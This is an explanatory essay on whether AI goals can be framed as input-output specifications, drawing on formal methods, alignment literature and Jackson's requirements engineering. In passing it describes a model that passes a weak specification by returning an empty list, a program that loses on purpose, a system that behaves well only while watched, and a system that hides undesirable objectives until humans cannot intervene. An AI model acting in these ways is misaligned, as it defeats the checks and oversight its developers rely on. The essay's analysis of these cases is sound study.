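# AI goals as input-output specifications, and the gap to high-level instructions

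## What a specification is

In computer science, a specification states what a program must do, but not how. For a program that takes an input and returns an output, it defines which outputs are acceptable for each possible input. Programmers have reasoned this way since the late 1960s, when Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed logical rules for proving that a program meets its specification. Artificial intelligence researchers have since used the word to describe the goals people set for AI systems, though it fits some goals better than others. Some goals come with a specification or immediately suggest one. Others are expressed in a sentence of ordinary language that describes what someone wants achieved but leaves open which output is right for which input. A goal of this second kind is a high-level goal, and the words a person uses to give it to a system are an instruction.

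Two office tasks show the difference. An employer has received a pile of applications for a job. The sorting task is to put them in order of date, and the hiring task is to choose the best candidate. Both tasks start with the same applications, and a manager could assign either one to an assistant in a short sentence.

### Inputs, outputs and the relation between them

Let *X* be the set of possible inputs and *Y* the set of possible outputs. In the sorting task, *X* contains every list of applications the office might receive, and *Y* contains every list of applications a program might return. An input-output specification is a relation *S* between *X* and *Y*, the set of all pairs (*x*, *y*) where *y* is an acceptable output for *x*. The domain of *S*, written dom(*S*), is the set of inputs that have at least one acceptable output.

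A program turns each input *x* into an output *f*(*x*). The program satisfies *S* when:

for every *x* in dom(*S*), the pair (*x*, *f*(*x*)) is in *S*.

Ernst illustrates the rule with an artificial example in *Comparing procedure specifications*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington. The specification *S* covers one input, 0, and allows any odd integer as the output. The program always returns 3, so its behaviour includes the pairs (0, 3), (1, 3) and (2, 3), of which only (0, 3) is in *S*. The program still satisfies the specification, because 1 and 2 lie outside the domain, where any behaviour is allowed. Ernst adds that calling a program "correct" is meaningless without naming the specification, and that when the two disagree, either may need to change.

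*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a specification as a logical proposition over the program's input and output alone. It doesn't describe the program's inner workings, so programs with quite different algorithms can satisfy it.

Some specifications allow exactly one correct output for each input, while others allow several. For example, if the input is a perfect square and the output may be either of its square roots, then 4 has two acceptable outputs, 2 and −2, and a program that always returns the positive root satisfies the specification. MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2026), a course text, calls such a specification "underdetermined" and warns against confusing it with a program that behaves unpredictably. The programmer chooses among the acceptable outputs, usually once, when writing the code. *Programming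 Without Refinement* (Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues, 2018) gives an example on the natural numbers with a wider range of acceptable outputs, from the square of the input to its cube. Programs that return the square, the cube or the midpoint between them all satisfy it. A program that returns its input unchanged does not, because it is correct only for 0 and 1.

A specification is total if its domain is all of *X*, and partial if some inputs have no acceptable output. Many sensible specifications are partial. For example, if inputs and outputs are real numbers and the output must be a square root of the input, then −1 has no acceptable output.

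For this reason programmers usually write a specification in two parts. The precondition is a condition on the input alone and marks the inputs for which the program has to work. The postcondition is a condition on the input and output together and marks the acceptable outputs. For the square root, the precondition is that the input is not negative, and the postcondition is that the output squared equals the input. Meyer and Weber (2025), in *Meanings as programs*, ask whether the precondition is necessary, since the postcondition already has its own domain. They keep it because a relation borrowed from elsewhere may leave out some inputs that matter or include some that don't. They call a specification feasible when every input that meets the precondition has at least one acceptable output.

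People can also state *S* either as a table that lists pairs one by one or as a rule that covers all of them at once. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates" to show how much an ordinary sentence can leave unclear. One reading keeps a single copy of every number. Another removes every number that occurs more than once, so that the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 3, 4. A programmer's test is one row of a table, and a test with this input and output distinguishes the two readings. However, a program that returned 1, 3, 4 for every input would also pass it. A rule, such as "a number is in the output exactly when it occurs once in the input", covers even lists that nobody has thought of yet.

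### Sorting the applications

Suppose the pile holds three applications, from Ada (3 March), Ben (1 March) and Cho (3 March). The obvious postcondition is that the output is sorted by date.

Requiring only that no two applications be in the wrong order is too weak. The list Ben, Ada, Cho correctly passes, but so does Ben, Ben, Ben. The empty list also passes, since it has no applications to put in the wrong order, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the specification. The fix, used in the teaching text *Specifications in Practice*, is to also require that the output contain exactly the input's items, each as many times as it occurs in the input. That condition would also be too weak on its own, because a program could return the pile unchanged. Together, the two conditions allow only Ben, Ada, Cho and Ben, Cho, Ada.

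There are two right answers because Ada and Cho applied on the same day. A single right answer requires a total order, in which any two different items have a definite first and second, as whole numbers do. Comparing applications by date doesn't meet this requirement. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a programming language with a language model inside its compiler. The model proves that the ordering is total in order to show that a sort has only one possible result.

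Professionals, like beginners, write specifications that incorrect programs can satisfy. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and had them write programs together with machine-checked proofs that the programs complied. One specification was meant to describe sorting a list and dropping its duplicates. It required the output to be in order, and it required an item to be in the output exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the output. An empty output meets the second condition because no item is in it, which makes both halves of the condition false for every item. One model wrote a program that returned the empty list for every input, and the proof was accepted. When the team inspected a random sample of successful results by hand, roughly 9% of the specifications turned out to be too weak. Lahiri's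 own formal version of "remove duplicates" has a small flaw of this kind. It checks that every number in the output occurs once in the input and that every number occurring once in the input is in the output, so an output that repeats a number, such as 1, 1, 3, 4, can pass both checks.

A specification can also be too strong, meaning that it rejects acceptable outputs. If it also required applications with the same date to be in alphabetical order, it would reject Ben, Cho, Ada, which the office would have been happy with. A program that keeps tied applications in order of arrival would then fail, even though nobody needs them in alphabetical order. *CodeSpecBench* (2026), a test of how well language models write specifications, includes a real case in which the task was to build a tree, a branching data structure, but the model's specification required the output to be a list. The specification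 rejected the right answer because the testing program passed it as a tree object.

A more serious mistake leaves no acceptable output at all. If the postcondition is that each date must be later than the one before it, no arrangement of Ada, Ben and Cho meets it. With only the relation *S*, the pile has no pair in *S* and so drops out of the domain, and the definition of satisfaction no longer requires a program to handle it. A separate precondition prevents this, because the pile still meets the precondition and the program must still produce an acceptable output. The specification is then plainly infeasible. Ernst describes the extreme case, a specification that covers every input and has a postcondition nothing can meet, as "so strong as to be useless".

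In MIT's definition, one specification is stronger than another, and the other weaker, if the programs that satisfy it are a strict subset of those that satisfy the other. Anyone with the two texts can in principle work out which is stronger. "Too strong" and "too weak", by contrast, compare a specification with what somebody wants. Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook, defines "in order" in two ways, once by comparing neighbours and once by comparing any two positions, and has students prove that the definitions agree. The exercise raises confidence in the specification, but, in the chapter's words, "you can't prove that you have the right specification."

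### Whether one exists, whether anyone can write it, whether anyone can check it

Three questions about a task are easy to confuse: whether a specification exists, whether someone can write it down, and whether someone can check an output against it.

In a trivial mathematical sense, a specification always exists, because any set of input-output pairs is a relation. In a more useful sense, a specification exists if what people want settles, for every input and output, whether that output is acceptable for that input. This holds even if nobody has written the specification down. Putting things in date order meets this condition.

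A specification can exist even if nobody knows how to write it down. For example, some websites ask visitors to click on the squares that contain a traffic light. People agree about nearly all the squares, so a specification more or less exists. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) counts this among the tasks for which a designer can fairly easily write a precise description. That is true of a description in English, but the program receives a grid of pixels, and nobody knows how to write a usable rule that defines a traffic light in terms of pixels.

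Checking an output requires an oracle, which is anything that can determine whether the output is right for a given input. It may be a program, a record or a person. For sorting, a short program can check that the output is in order and contains exactly the same items as the input. But some clear specifications cannot be fully checked by any program. For example, "Answer yes if the computer program in the input eventually stops, and no if it runs for ever" has one right output for every input, but no program can check every answer to it.

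In practice, it is hard to separate a model's ability to write a specification from its ability to check one. Yang and colleagues wrote formal specifications by hand for 164 small programming problems, which took several person-weeks of expert effort. They then had language models from late 2025 write their own. A specification passed if a model could prove that it allowed all the right test outputs and could not prove that it allowed any of the wrong ones. The best model scored 28%. Much of the shortfall may lie in the checking, because even when the models were given the experts' specifications, the best one completed the proofs for the right outputs on only 50 of the 164 problems, or 30%.

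Oracles can also be wrong. In another case from *CodeSpecBench*, a model's specification lost marks as too weak because it allowed an arrangement that the benchmark's oracle had labelled incorrect. The arrangement was one of several right answers to the task.

### Systems that learn

For the sorting task, a programmer writes the rules and the computer follows them. A learned system instead gets its behaviour from training on data or feedback. Its core is a formula with a great many numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts.

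The simplest method uses labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the right output, such as many thousands of pictures marked "traffic light" or "no traffic light". The designer also chooses an objective function, which measures how badly the system does on the examples. The simplest objective function is the share of examples the system gets wrong, but in practice designers use a smoother measure that falls as the errors shrink. The training procedure runs the system on some examples, computes the error, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. The trained system then receives unlabelled pictures. The procedure does not guarantee that the system satisfies a specification on every input, so designers report how often it is right. Benabdelali and colleagues define the corresponding quantity for ordinary programs, called reliability, as the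 probability that a program's output is acceptable for an input drawn at random from a stated distribution.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from numerical rewards and doesn't need to be given right answers. It makes a series of choices, sees what follows each one, and collects rewards along the way. Training makes the choices that led to high totals more likely. A designer can write the reward as a formula, such as points in a game, or derive it from people's judgements. Rudner and Toner describe an experiment in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip without anyone having to write down what a backflip is. People watched pairs of short videos and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. From several hundred of these choices, the system learned to predict what people would prefer, and the prediction served as the reward.

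A language model is first trained on examples whose input is a stretch of text and whose target is the next word, or piece of a word, so any existing text supplies the right answers. To produce a reply, the model computes how likely each possible next piece is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers then train the model further on instructions paired with good replies, and on rewards for replies that people or automatic checks rate highly. When a user later types an instruction, it enters the model as part of the input, alongside any documents the user supplies. No separate step turns the instruction into a relation *S*. Where the wording is ambiguous, the reply follows patterns from training. For example, a model asked to remove duplicates from a list will typically write code that keeps one copy of each number, as Lahiri observes, even if the user had the other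 reading in mind.

A manager could give such a model either of the office tasks. For the sorting task, the manager could also write the precondition and postcondition in two lines, and a clerk could check any output against them. The hiring task has the same set of inputs, and each output is the name of one applicant. Its precondition is that the pile holds at least one application. But the only postcondition the manager can write is "the output is the best candidate", and a clerk with the pile and a name cannot tell from that sentence whether the name meets it.

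## Treating an AI system's goal as a specification

The designers of an AI system want certain outputs for certain inputs. These input-output pairs make up a relation *S*, the intended specification. An AI system is usually called "aligned" if it does, or tries to do, what somebody wants. On one account of AI goals, the goal is *S*, and a system is aligned to the extent that its behaviour satisfies *S*. On this account, a hiring system is aligned if it names an acceptable candidate for every pile of applications, whatever goes on inside it.

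The phrase "to the extent" needs a measure, because satisfaction is all or nothing. Reliability, the chance of an acceptable output, is the obvious choice, but it treats all errors alike. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and is meant to supply two towns, but supplies only one of them during certain kinds of storm. If such storms fill one hour in ten thousand, the system is 99.99% reliable even though the other town loses power in every one of them. To rank systems sensibly, a designer would also have to say how bad each error is, which *S* doesn't specify.

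### Defining the behaviour, then obtaining it

On this account, researchers building an AI system first define the behaviour they want and then look for a method that produces it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, calls this the definition-optimization decomposition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) orders technical research in much the same way but adds a third step. Researchers specify the desired behaviour, design a system that meets the specification, and then verify that it does.

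The definition need not cover everything. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) ranks safety specifications by level, with level 0 meaning there is none. At level 2, the specification is written in ordinary language and interpreted by an AI system whose workings nobody can inspect. At level 7, it "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts." Engineers routinely write narrower specifications for automatic controllers, and a medical research system could have one that limits how dangerous its proposed molecules may be. The hiring manager could require that the output be a name from the pile and that the person named hold any licence the job legally requires. A clerk could check both conditions, and they would rule out many bad outputs without determining which candidate is best.

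Shah worries about the whole approach because a small error in the definition may lead to very bad results once a powerful system optimises for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues instead that the danger of a mismatch between the specified goal and the human one depends on the task, the environment and the actions open to the system, so a mismatch alone does not establish a serious defect. The sorting specification, for example, leaves the order of tied applications open, which is harmless. The disagreement is partly about which behaviour a capable system will settle on. A system that searches widely for high-scoring behaviour is more likely to find cases where the definition differs from what the designers want.

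*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also describes the target as a set of acceptable policies among all possible policies. A policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation. The programs that satisfy a relation *S* form such a set, but some sets of policies do not come from any *S*. Suppose Ada and Ben are equally good, and the office would accept either but requires that the order of the pile not affect the choice. A program that names whichever of them comes first gives an acceptable name every time but still breaks the rule. No relation can express the rule exactly, because a relation applies to each pile separately, while the rule depends on the choices made for two piles. Requiring Ada every time would enforce the rule, but it would also exclude a program that always chose Ben, which the office would accept. Fairness and consistency often involve comparisons of this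 kind, so the specification account works better for them if it treats the policy as the thing to be specified.

### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

In 2018 Ortega and Maini, of DeepMind's safety team, distinguished three specifications of an AI system. The ideal specification is what the designers have in mind, the design specification is what they implement, and the revealed specification is what the system does. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses the gap between the ideal and design specifications to define misspecification.

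Rudner and Toner illustrate the terms with a robot that has to carry a mug. Ideally, the robot moves the mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification might be a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is how the robot behaves when used in a real room.

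The formula is too weak because it doesn't penalise a robot that cracks the mug by setting it down too hard, as long as the robot is on time, in the right place and clear of other objects. It is also too strong because, if the mug belongs on a crowded shelf, it penalises the robot for putting the mug there, close to the other mugs.

"Specification" has slightly different meanings across the three terms. The ideal and design specifications both separate better behaviour from worse, whereas a revealed specification records behaviour and is closer to the program's function *f* than to the relation *S*. It covers only observed inputs, and it can't be wrong about what the system did. Comparing it with the ideal specification shows whether something has failed, and comparing it with the design specification helps locate the failure.

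Rudner and Toner describe an experimental Amazon résumé tool that gave applicants one to five stars and learned from the résumés of people the company had hired before. The ideal specification was to give high ratings to strong candidates, but the design specification was, in effect, to give them to candidates who resembled past hires. After several months, engineers found that the tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The training had worked quite well, in that the tool reproduced the gender disparity in the company's hiring. Most of the failure came from the difference between the ideal and design specifications, so a more accurate imitation of past hiring would not have removed it.

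It isn't always easy to tell whether a failure lies in the specification, partly because the term is defined differently. For a system that learns from rewards, *Alignment of Language Agents* counts the training environment and the learning algorithm as part of the specification, along with the reward. Rudner and Toner restrict the term to the objective. Suppose the mug robot trained only in empty rooms and then knocked over a vase. Under the broad definition, the designers misspecified the task by choosing the wrong rooms, but under the narrow one, the objective may have been correct and the robot failed to learn what it implied. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* advises against automatically blaming the objective and recommends tracing each failure to specification, learning, execution or some interaction among them.

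### Which inputs count

A system can behave well on every input it has received so far and badly on the next one, so anyone who claims it is aligned has to say which inputs the claim covers. Carlsmith calls a system "fully aligned" if it shows no misaligned behaviour in response to any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of our universe, and "practically aligned" if it shows none in response to the inputs it will in fact receive.

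An input is information that arrives through the channels the designers intended, such as a text prompt. Rewriting the system's parameters doesn't count, just as we don't expect a soldier's loyalty to survive every kind of brain surgery. The range of physically possible inputs is enormous. It covers situations as unlikely as a nuclear bomb, a large asteroid and lightning all hitting a bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond, but not a change in the laws of physics.

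With such a wide range of inputs, the designers won't have intentions about every one. Carlsmith notes that there may be no answer to whether the designers of a robot intended a particular reaction to an asteroid impact, since they never considered one. In a specification, the asteroid lies outside dom(*S*), where any behaviour at all satisfies *S*. Although harmless for a square-root program, this convention is dangerous for a machine that can do damage. Carlsmith suggests asking what the designers would not have wanted, and adds that a system could shut down in a controlled way, or ask people for guidance, when it meets an input it was not designed for. A designer can write this into *S* by pairing every remaining input with "stop and ask". This makes the specification total, but the system still has to recognise those inputs.

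However, Carlsmith's definition considers the cause of a system's behaviour as well as its output. Misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour that arises from problems with the system's objectives. If a trading system tries to make money but loses it because it misjudged a share price, the loss is unintended but not misaligned. Carlsmith compares an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who steals from the company. The specification account puts both employees in the same class, because neither produced what the employer wanted.

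Carlsmith concedes that there is not yet a rigorous way to distinguish problems with objectives from other problems. He writes that, if necessary, researchers could stop talking about alignment and talk only about unintended behaviour, or only about catastrophic behaviour. The first option is very close to the specification account.

### Conceptions judged by outputs, and others

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, separate three ideals that researchers call "AI alignment". One of them, Task Reliability, is effectively the specification account. It holds that a system is aligned if it does what people want, which researchers assess by comparing its measurable behaviour with its developers' intentions. By this standard, reducing the number of false statements a language model makes and improving the captions an image model writes both count as alignment work.

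Their wording is stricter than requiring outputs to satisfy a relation, because it counts a system as misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the "maximally competent" ones. If three applicants would all do the job well, a specification can accept any of them, but under a standard of maximal competence, a system that names the second best is partly misaligned.

Under Social Judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society. This criterion also concerns outputs, but it applies to their combined effect. It is unremarkable for one office to hire a graduate of a certain university, but if a thousand offices use the same tool and all hire from that university, other graduates are shut out, even though each office may be content with its own choice. Jha and colleagues give the example of recommender systems that maximise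 clicks, as their designers wish, and are accused of fostering addiction or polarisation.

Takeover Avoidance concerns what a system optimises for. The worry is that a future system with undesirable objectives could hide them until people could no longer interfere. Its outputs might look right for a long time, so a record of good outputs would be weak evidence of alignment. According to Jha and colleagues, the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared in this research, around 2016, before people began using it to mean good task performance.

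Jha and colleagues show that doing what people want and avoiding what they don't want are logically equivalent. Where *Da* means "the system performs action *a*" and *Wa* means "the developers want *a*", "if *Da* then *Wa*" is equivalent to "if not *Wa* then not *Da*". In practice the two differ because people check different things. A developer can score a model on a list of maths problems, but nobody can list every way it might go wrong. A system that does nothing also satisfies the formula, since there is no action for the developers to object to. An input-output specification rules out such a system by requiring an acceptable output for every input in its domain.

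### What it takes to have a goal

So far, "the system's goal" has meant the goal people have for the system. In everyday speech, a goal belongs to whoever pursues it, and philosophers disagree about what a machine would need to have one of its own.

The least demanding account of what it takes to have a goal comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, Dung (2023) adopts a version on which a system has a goal when attributing that goal is useful for predicting, understanding or controlling its behaviour. Such attributions are usually useful when the system heads for the same state from many different situations and returns to it after a disturbance. For example, if assuming that a chess computer aims to capture the queen helps its opponent predict its moves, then on this view the computer has that goal. Dung adds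 that the goal does not depend only on the observer, because the pattern in the behaviour is real.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, turn the idea into a number. They work with small artificial worlds in which each action in each state leads to one definite next state. One way to generate a policy is to pick its actions at random. Another is to pick a reward function at random and compute a policy that earns close to the maximum reward. The goal-directedness of a policy π is how much likelier the reward method is to produce it:

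*G*(π) = P(π | reward method) / P(π | random method).

If the two methods are equally likely to begin with, this ratio equals *p*/(1 − *p*) by Bayes' rule, where *p* is the probability that a policy like this one came from the reward method. When *p* is 0.8, the score is 4.

To estimate *p*, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 worlds with ten states and four actions each. They computed the best policy for half of the worlds, assigned random policies to the rest, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that scored as more goal-directed did this less often and moved through states that led to more other states.

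Xu and Rivera then tried something similar on a language model, Llama 2 7B. They trained copies of it on maths problems, computing the error from every token (a word or piece of a word) for some copies and from only a few random tokens for others. A classifier learned to tell the two kinds of copy apart by their internal activity, even when the copies had trained on a different set of problems. But the classifier detected a difference in training method, and showing that one kind of copy pursued a goal more than the other would take a further argument.

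Even a perfect measure of this sort would not show whether a system meets its specification, because it gives a high score to a policy that efficiently pursues some reward, regardless of who wanted that reward. For example, a hiring system that always selected the tallest applicant could score well.

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that to have a goal, a system must have learned to produce outputs because of what those outputs lead to. The learning process has to use information about how an output changes the next input and promote good results over a whole episode of interaction. Neither a pattern in behaviour nor a function is enough. A heart has a function, because it can do its job well or badly, but it pursues no goal.

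Most image classifiers fail this test. AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012, learned from labelled examples to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Classifying one picture as a panda did not affect which picture came next, so AlexNet had nothing to learn about the consequences of its outputs. In Butlin's terms, it therefore has a function but not a goal.

DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games, passes. It estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*, meaning the total reward it can expect to follow. After each action it receives a reward *R*, sees the new state *s*′, and shifts its estimate in the direction of the error

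*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *a*′ is the best-looking action in the new state and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and opening a chest earns 10 points. The first time the system opens the chest, the error is 10. If the estimate moves the full distance, opening the chest is now worth 10. The next time the system walks to the chest, which earns nothing in itself, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so walking there becomes valuable too. The system comes to walk to the chest because of what walking there makes possible.

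Butlin argues that learning from rewards isn't enough for a system to have goals. Systems that only learn which of several fixed options brings the most reward are excluded, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. A hiring system that received a pile of applications, named a candidate, got a score and moved on to an unrelated pile would be excluded for the same reason. One that learned to arrange interviews because of what they would reveal might qualify. Butlin also denies goals to language models that have only learned to predict the next word. Developers now commonly add reinforcement learning, and whether the resulting models have goals depends on how that training works.

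AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, as Carlsmith reports, calls a system "intent aligned" with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. The system needs something like a hypothesis about the person's wishes and has to act on it; wanting the same things as the person is not enough. Suppose an assistant names Ada because it believes the manager wants the most experienced applicant, but the manager in fact wants somebody who will stay for years and would have preferred Ben. The assistant gave the wrong output but is still intent aligned, because it was trying to do what the manager wanted. Learning more about the manager would improve its choices.

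This suggests dividing the work differently. Shah prefers to first build a system that is trying to do what people want, and then make it competent. New employees, for example, often sincerely try to help without anyone having defined the right behaviour for every situation. Shah also argues that splitting the problem into definition and optimization fits awkwardly with a system that talks to people as it works, because the split seems to require the whole definition in advance.

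A defender of specifications can answer the last point by defining the input as the conversation so far and allowing the output to be a question. "Which matters more, experience or staying on?" may then be an acceptable reply to the pile. The designer still has to decide when asking is acceptable, because a system that never stopped asking would never fill the job. "Trying" is also hard to define. If a system very skillfully pursues a badly mistaken idea of what the manager wants, it isn't obvious whether to call it a helpful system with a false belief or a system with a different goal.

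### Perfect play, weak play and imitation

Suppose two programs never lose at noughts and crosses. One looks up its move in a table of the few thousand positions that can arise. The other takes in the rules and the position, works through every way the game could continue, and picks the move whose worst outcome is best. If they break ties in the same way, they always make the same moves. A specification *S* pairs each position with the moves that don't throw away a win or a draw. Both programs satisfy *S*, so on the specification account they are equally aligned with a designer who wants perfect play.

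If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program plays perfectly again once someone enters the new rules. The table still makes its old moves and loses to any attentive opponent. Someone who assumed that both programs were trying to win would have correctly predicted the searching program's behaviour, but not the table's.

The specification account can capture this difference if the input includes the rules as well as the position. The old table then fails on many of the inputs with the reversed rules. But a programmer could add a second table for the reversed game, and the two programs would match again. For any finite list of inputs, some table gives the same outputs as the search. We can therefore use a specification to tell programs apart by their outputs, but not by how they produce them. Butlin's account doesn't separate these programs either. On that account,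 neither has a goal because neither learned anything, since even the search plans with rules that its programmer supplied.

Dung describes a simple chess program that loses even to mediocre opponents, although its designer wants it to play well. The program is trying to win in every useful sense, since it takes undefended pieces, protects its king and goes for checkmate when it finds one. It loses because it doesn't look far enough ahead. Dung concludes that the program is aligned but incapable, so good behaviour is not necessary for alignment. Good behaviour isn't sufficient either, because a person may do what someone else wants under threat, and a designer might control an AI system with conflicting goals in the same way.

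On the specification account, the weak program and a strong program that loses on purpose are both poorly aligned. This is the account's clearest drawback, because the two need different repairs. More computing time would help the weak program but might make the other one better at losing. Their outputs do contain evidence of the difference, since the weak program takes a free queen and the other may well decline it. But to interpret that evidence, an investigator has to compare the moves with two specifications, one for winning and one for losing, and judge which explains the mistakes better. That is close to attributing a goal in Dennett's way.

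Agreement between systems can also mislead. Suppose two hiring programs name the same person for each of 500 past piles of applications. One relies on the results of a skills test. The other relies on which university the applicant attended, and in those piles the best test results all happened to come from one university. The programs would choose differently on a pile in which the best result came from elsewhere. The specification account handles this case well. If only one applicant in the new pile is acceptable, at least one of the programs fails on it, and the testing was incomplete. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where a system learns a goal that fits its training but departs from the intended one elsewhere. The specification account also handles a system that behaves well only while people are watching. If anything in the system's input reveals whether people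 are watching, Carlsmith's "fully aligned" covers both situations, and the system fails when they are not.

Butlin describes two systems that give the same output for every input, tested or not, so no input-output specification could distinguish them. The first is a reinforcement learner that has mastered an environment. Engineers record what it does in each state, then train the second system on those records, as labelled examples, until it copies the first exactly. Butlin holds that only the first is an agent, because it learned its actions from their consequences, whereas the copy learned to match a list of answers.

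### Whether a specification is a goal

With these cases in hand, the argument that a specification is not a goal can be set out in steps:

1. Whether a system satisfies a specification depends only on which outputs it gives for which inputs.
2. Two systems can give the same output for every input and yet differ in their goals.
3. If having a goal were the same as satisfying a specification, two systems with the same outputs would have the same goals.
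4. So having a goal is not the same as satisfying a specification.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of satisfaction, and premise 3 follows from premise 1. Only premise 2 is in dispute. Butlin's example of the copied game player supports it if goals depend on a system's history. On that view, as Butlin accepts, a perfect replica of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first, although it would walk and talk exactly as the adult does. Someone who finds this absurd will doubt that the copied game player lacks goals.

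On Dennett's view, premise 2 looks much weaker. If two systems behave alike in every possible situation, any goal that helps to predict one helps equally to predict the other. They could have different goals only if they behaved differently in some situation, perhaps one nobody has tried. Dung's wording leaves open a small possibility that systems that behave alike have different goals, because attributing a goal might also help people understand or control a system, and two systems with different insides might respond differently when an engineer tries to alter them.

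The same conclusion can be reached without premise 2. Every program satisfies many specifications at once. A program that sorts applications also satisfies "return a list as long as the input" and the relation that pairs each input with whatever the program returns. If each of these were a goal, every program would have countless goals, including the goal of doing exactly what it does. Such goals would be useless for predicting what happens next. This argument works on both Dennett's view and Butlin's, and it does not depend on claims about identical twins or swamp replicas.

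Both arguments concern goals that belong to the system. A designer can reply that specifying what a system should do makes no claim about its inner aims. A manager who writes "sorted by date, with every application kept" has said what the program is for, and could give the same specification to a filing clerk. The intended specification belongs to the manager, and the only question about the program is whether its outputs satisfy it. On this reading, the arguments don't refute the account, because it never identified *S* with anything inside the machine.

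The reply limits what "aligned" can mean. On this view, a pocket calculator is aligned, and so is a system that behaves well only because its operators control it, as long as that control holds on every relevant input. Dung would say the operators had dealt with the control problem without solving the alignment problem. A system that perfectly delivers something harmful is also aligned if that is what its designer wants.

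The narrower claim is enough for judging a system's outputs, but not for predicting them. Tests cover a tiny share of the inputs a system could receive, and predicting what it will do with the rest requires some idea of why it behaves as it does. The searching program's method is a reason to expect good play under new rules, but the table provides no such reason. So a designer who cares only about outputs still has reason to ask what a system is trying to do, because the answer is evidence about its outputs on untested inputs.

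The reply also assumes that the designer's wishes concern outputs. The ideal specification for the mug robot mentions a mug, a destination and a deadline. The robot's outputs are signals to its motors, and the designer cares about those only for their effect on the mug.

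## Goals about the world and specifications of the machine

Whether the mug robot's motor signals put the mug on the shelf depends on the mug's weight, the robot's grip and the shelf's height. Software engineers met the same difficulty in ordinary programs that involve no learning. In the early 1990s Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, working on formal methods for software, felt that they could not write meaningful specifications until they better understood what specifications are about. University courses now teach their answer as part of requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with working out what a system is for.

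*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) separates the machine from its environment. The machine is a computer and the program developers write for it. The environment is the part of the world that the machine interacts with and where people observe and judge its effects. For a lift, it includes the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. A requirement, *R*, is a condition on the environment that the customer wants the machine to bring about, such as "when someone presses the button on a floor, the lift comes to that floor". The customer can state it without mentioning a computer.

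### What the machine shares with the world

A machine affects the world only through events and states that belong to both, which Jackson calls shared phenomena. Switching on the lift motor is an event in both the program and the motor. A sensor in the shaft and a bit in the computer's memory share a state. Other phenomena are private. When a passenger gets tired of waiting and walks away, that event occurs only in the environment.

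A specification, *S*, is a condition on shared phenomena only. Jackson's *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* adds that the machine must control whatever the specification constrains, and that the constraints cannot refer to the future. A lift specification can constrain when the machine switches the motor on, because the machine controls the switch, but it cannot require the machine to make a sensor come on, because the environment controls the sensor.

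This is the same *S* as before, with the history of button presses and sensor readings as the input and the commands to the motor as the output. In *From Worlds to Machines*, Van Lamsweerde describes a model by the software engineer David Parnas in which a requirement is a mathematical relation between quantities in the world, and a specification is one between the software's inputs and outputs.

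### The formula and the lift

To get from the motor switch to the position of the lift car, an engineer needs facts about lifts. Jackson calls these environment assertions, *E*. They are true whatever the machine does, whereas *R* expresses a wish. The three fit together in a formula:

*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*

The sign ⊢ means that the right side can be deduced from the left. If the environment has the properties in *E* and the machine satisfies *S*, then *R* will be true.

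Suppose *R* is that the car rises to a certain floor and stops within a quarter of an inch of it. Jackson's lift has these properties, among others:

1. Switching the motor on with its polarity set to "up" makes the car start to rise within 0.2 seconds.
2. The car can move only vertically, from one floor to the next.
3. The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it.
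4. If the motor switches off while the car is rising, the car rises another 8 inches and halts.

The specification is to set the polarity to "up", switch the motor on, wait for the sensor at the chosen floor to come on, and then switch the motor off. The first two facts imply that the car rises towards the floor, and the third implies that the sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The machine then switches the motor off, and the fourth fact implies that the car halts 0.25 inches below the floor, which is just close enough. If the machine reacts a little late, the car can travel up to half an inch further without stopping too high.

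Jackson insists that the formula is an entailment, not an implication. The implication "if *E* and *S* are true, then *R* is true" would be another statement about the environment, and it could be true because of something nobody wrote down. Suppose the engineers forgot the fourth fact. The implication would still be true of this lift, because its car does coast 8 inches, but nobody could deduce *R* from the other three facts. If a mechanic later fitted a weaker brake, the implication might become false without any change to the documents. For the entailment to hold, *R* must follow from *E* and *S* without further knowledge of the environment, so every fact it relies on is written down where somebody can check it.

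### A requirement no lift controller can meet

Jackson then imagines a customer with an unusual extra requirement. If a passenger asks for a floor but leaves the lift before reaching it, the lift should cancel the request. This is easy to state formally, but no machine can ensure it with ordinary lift equipment.

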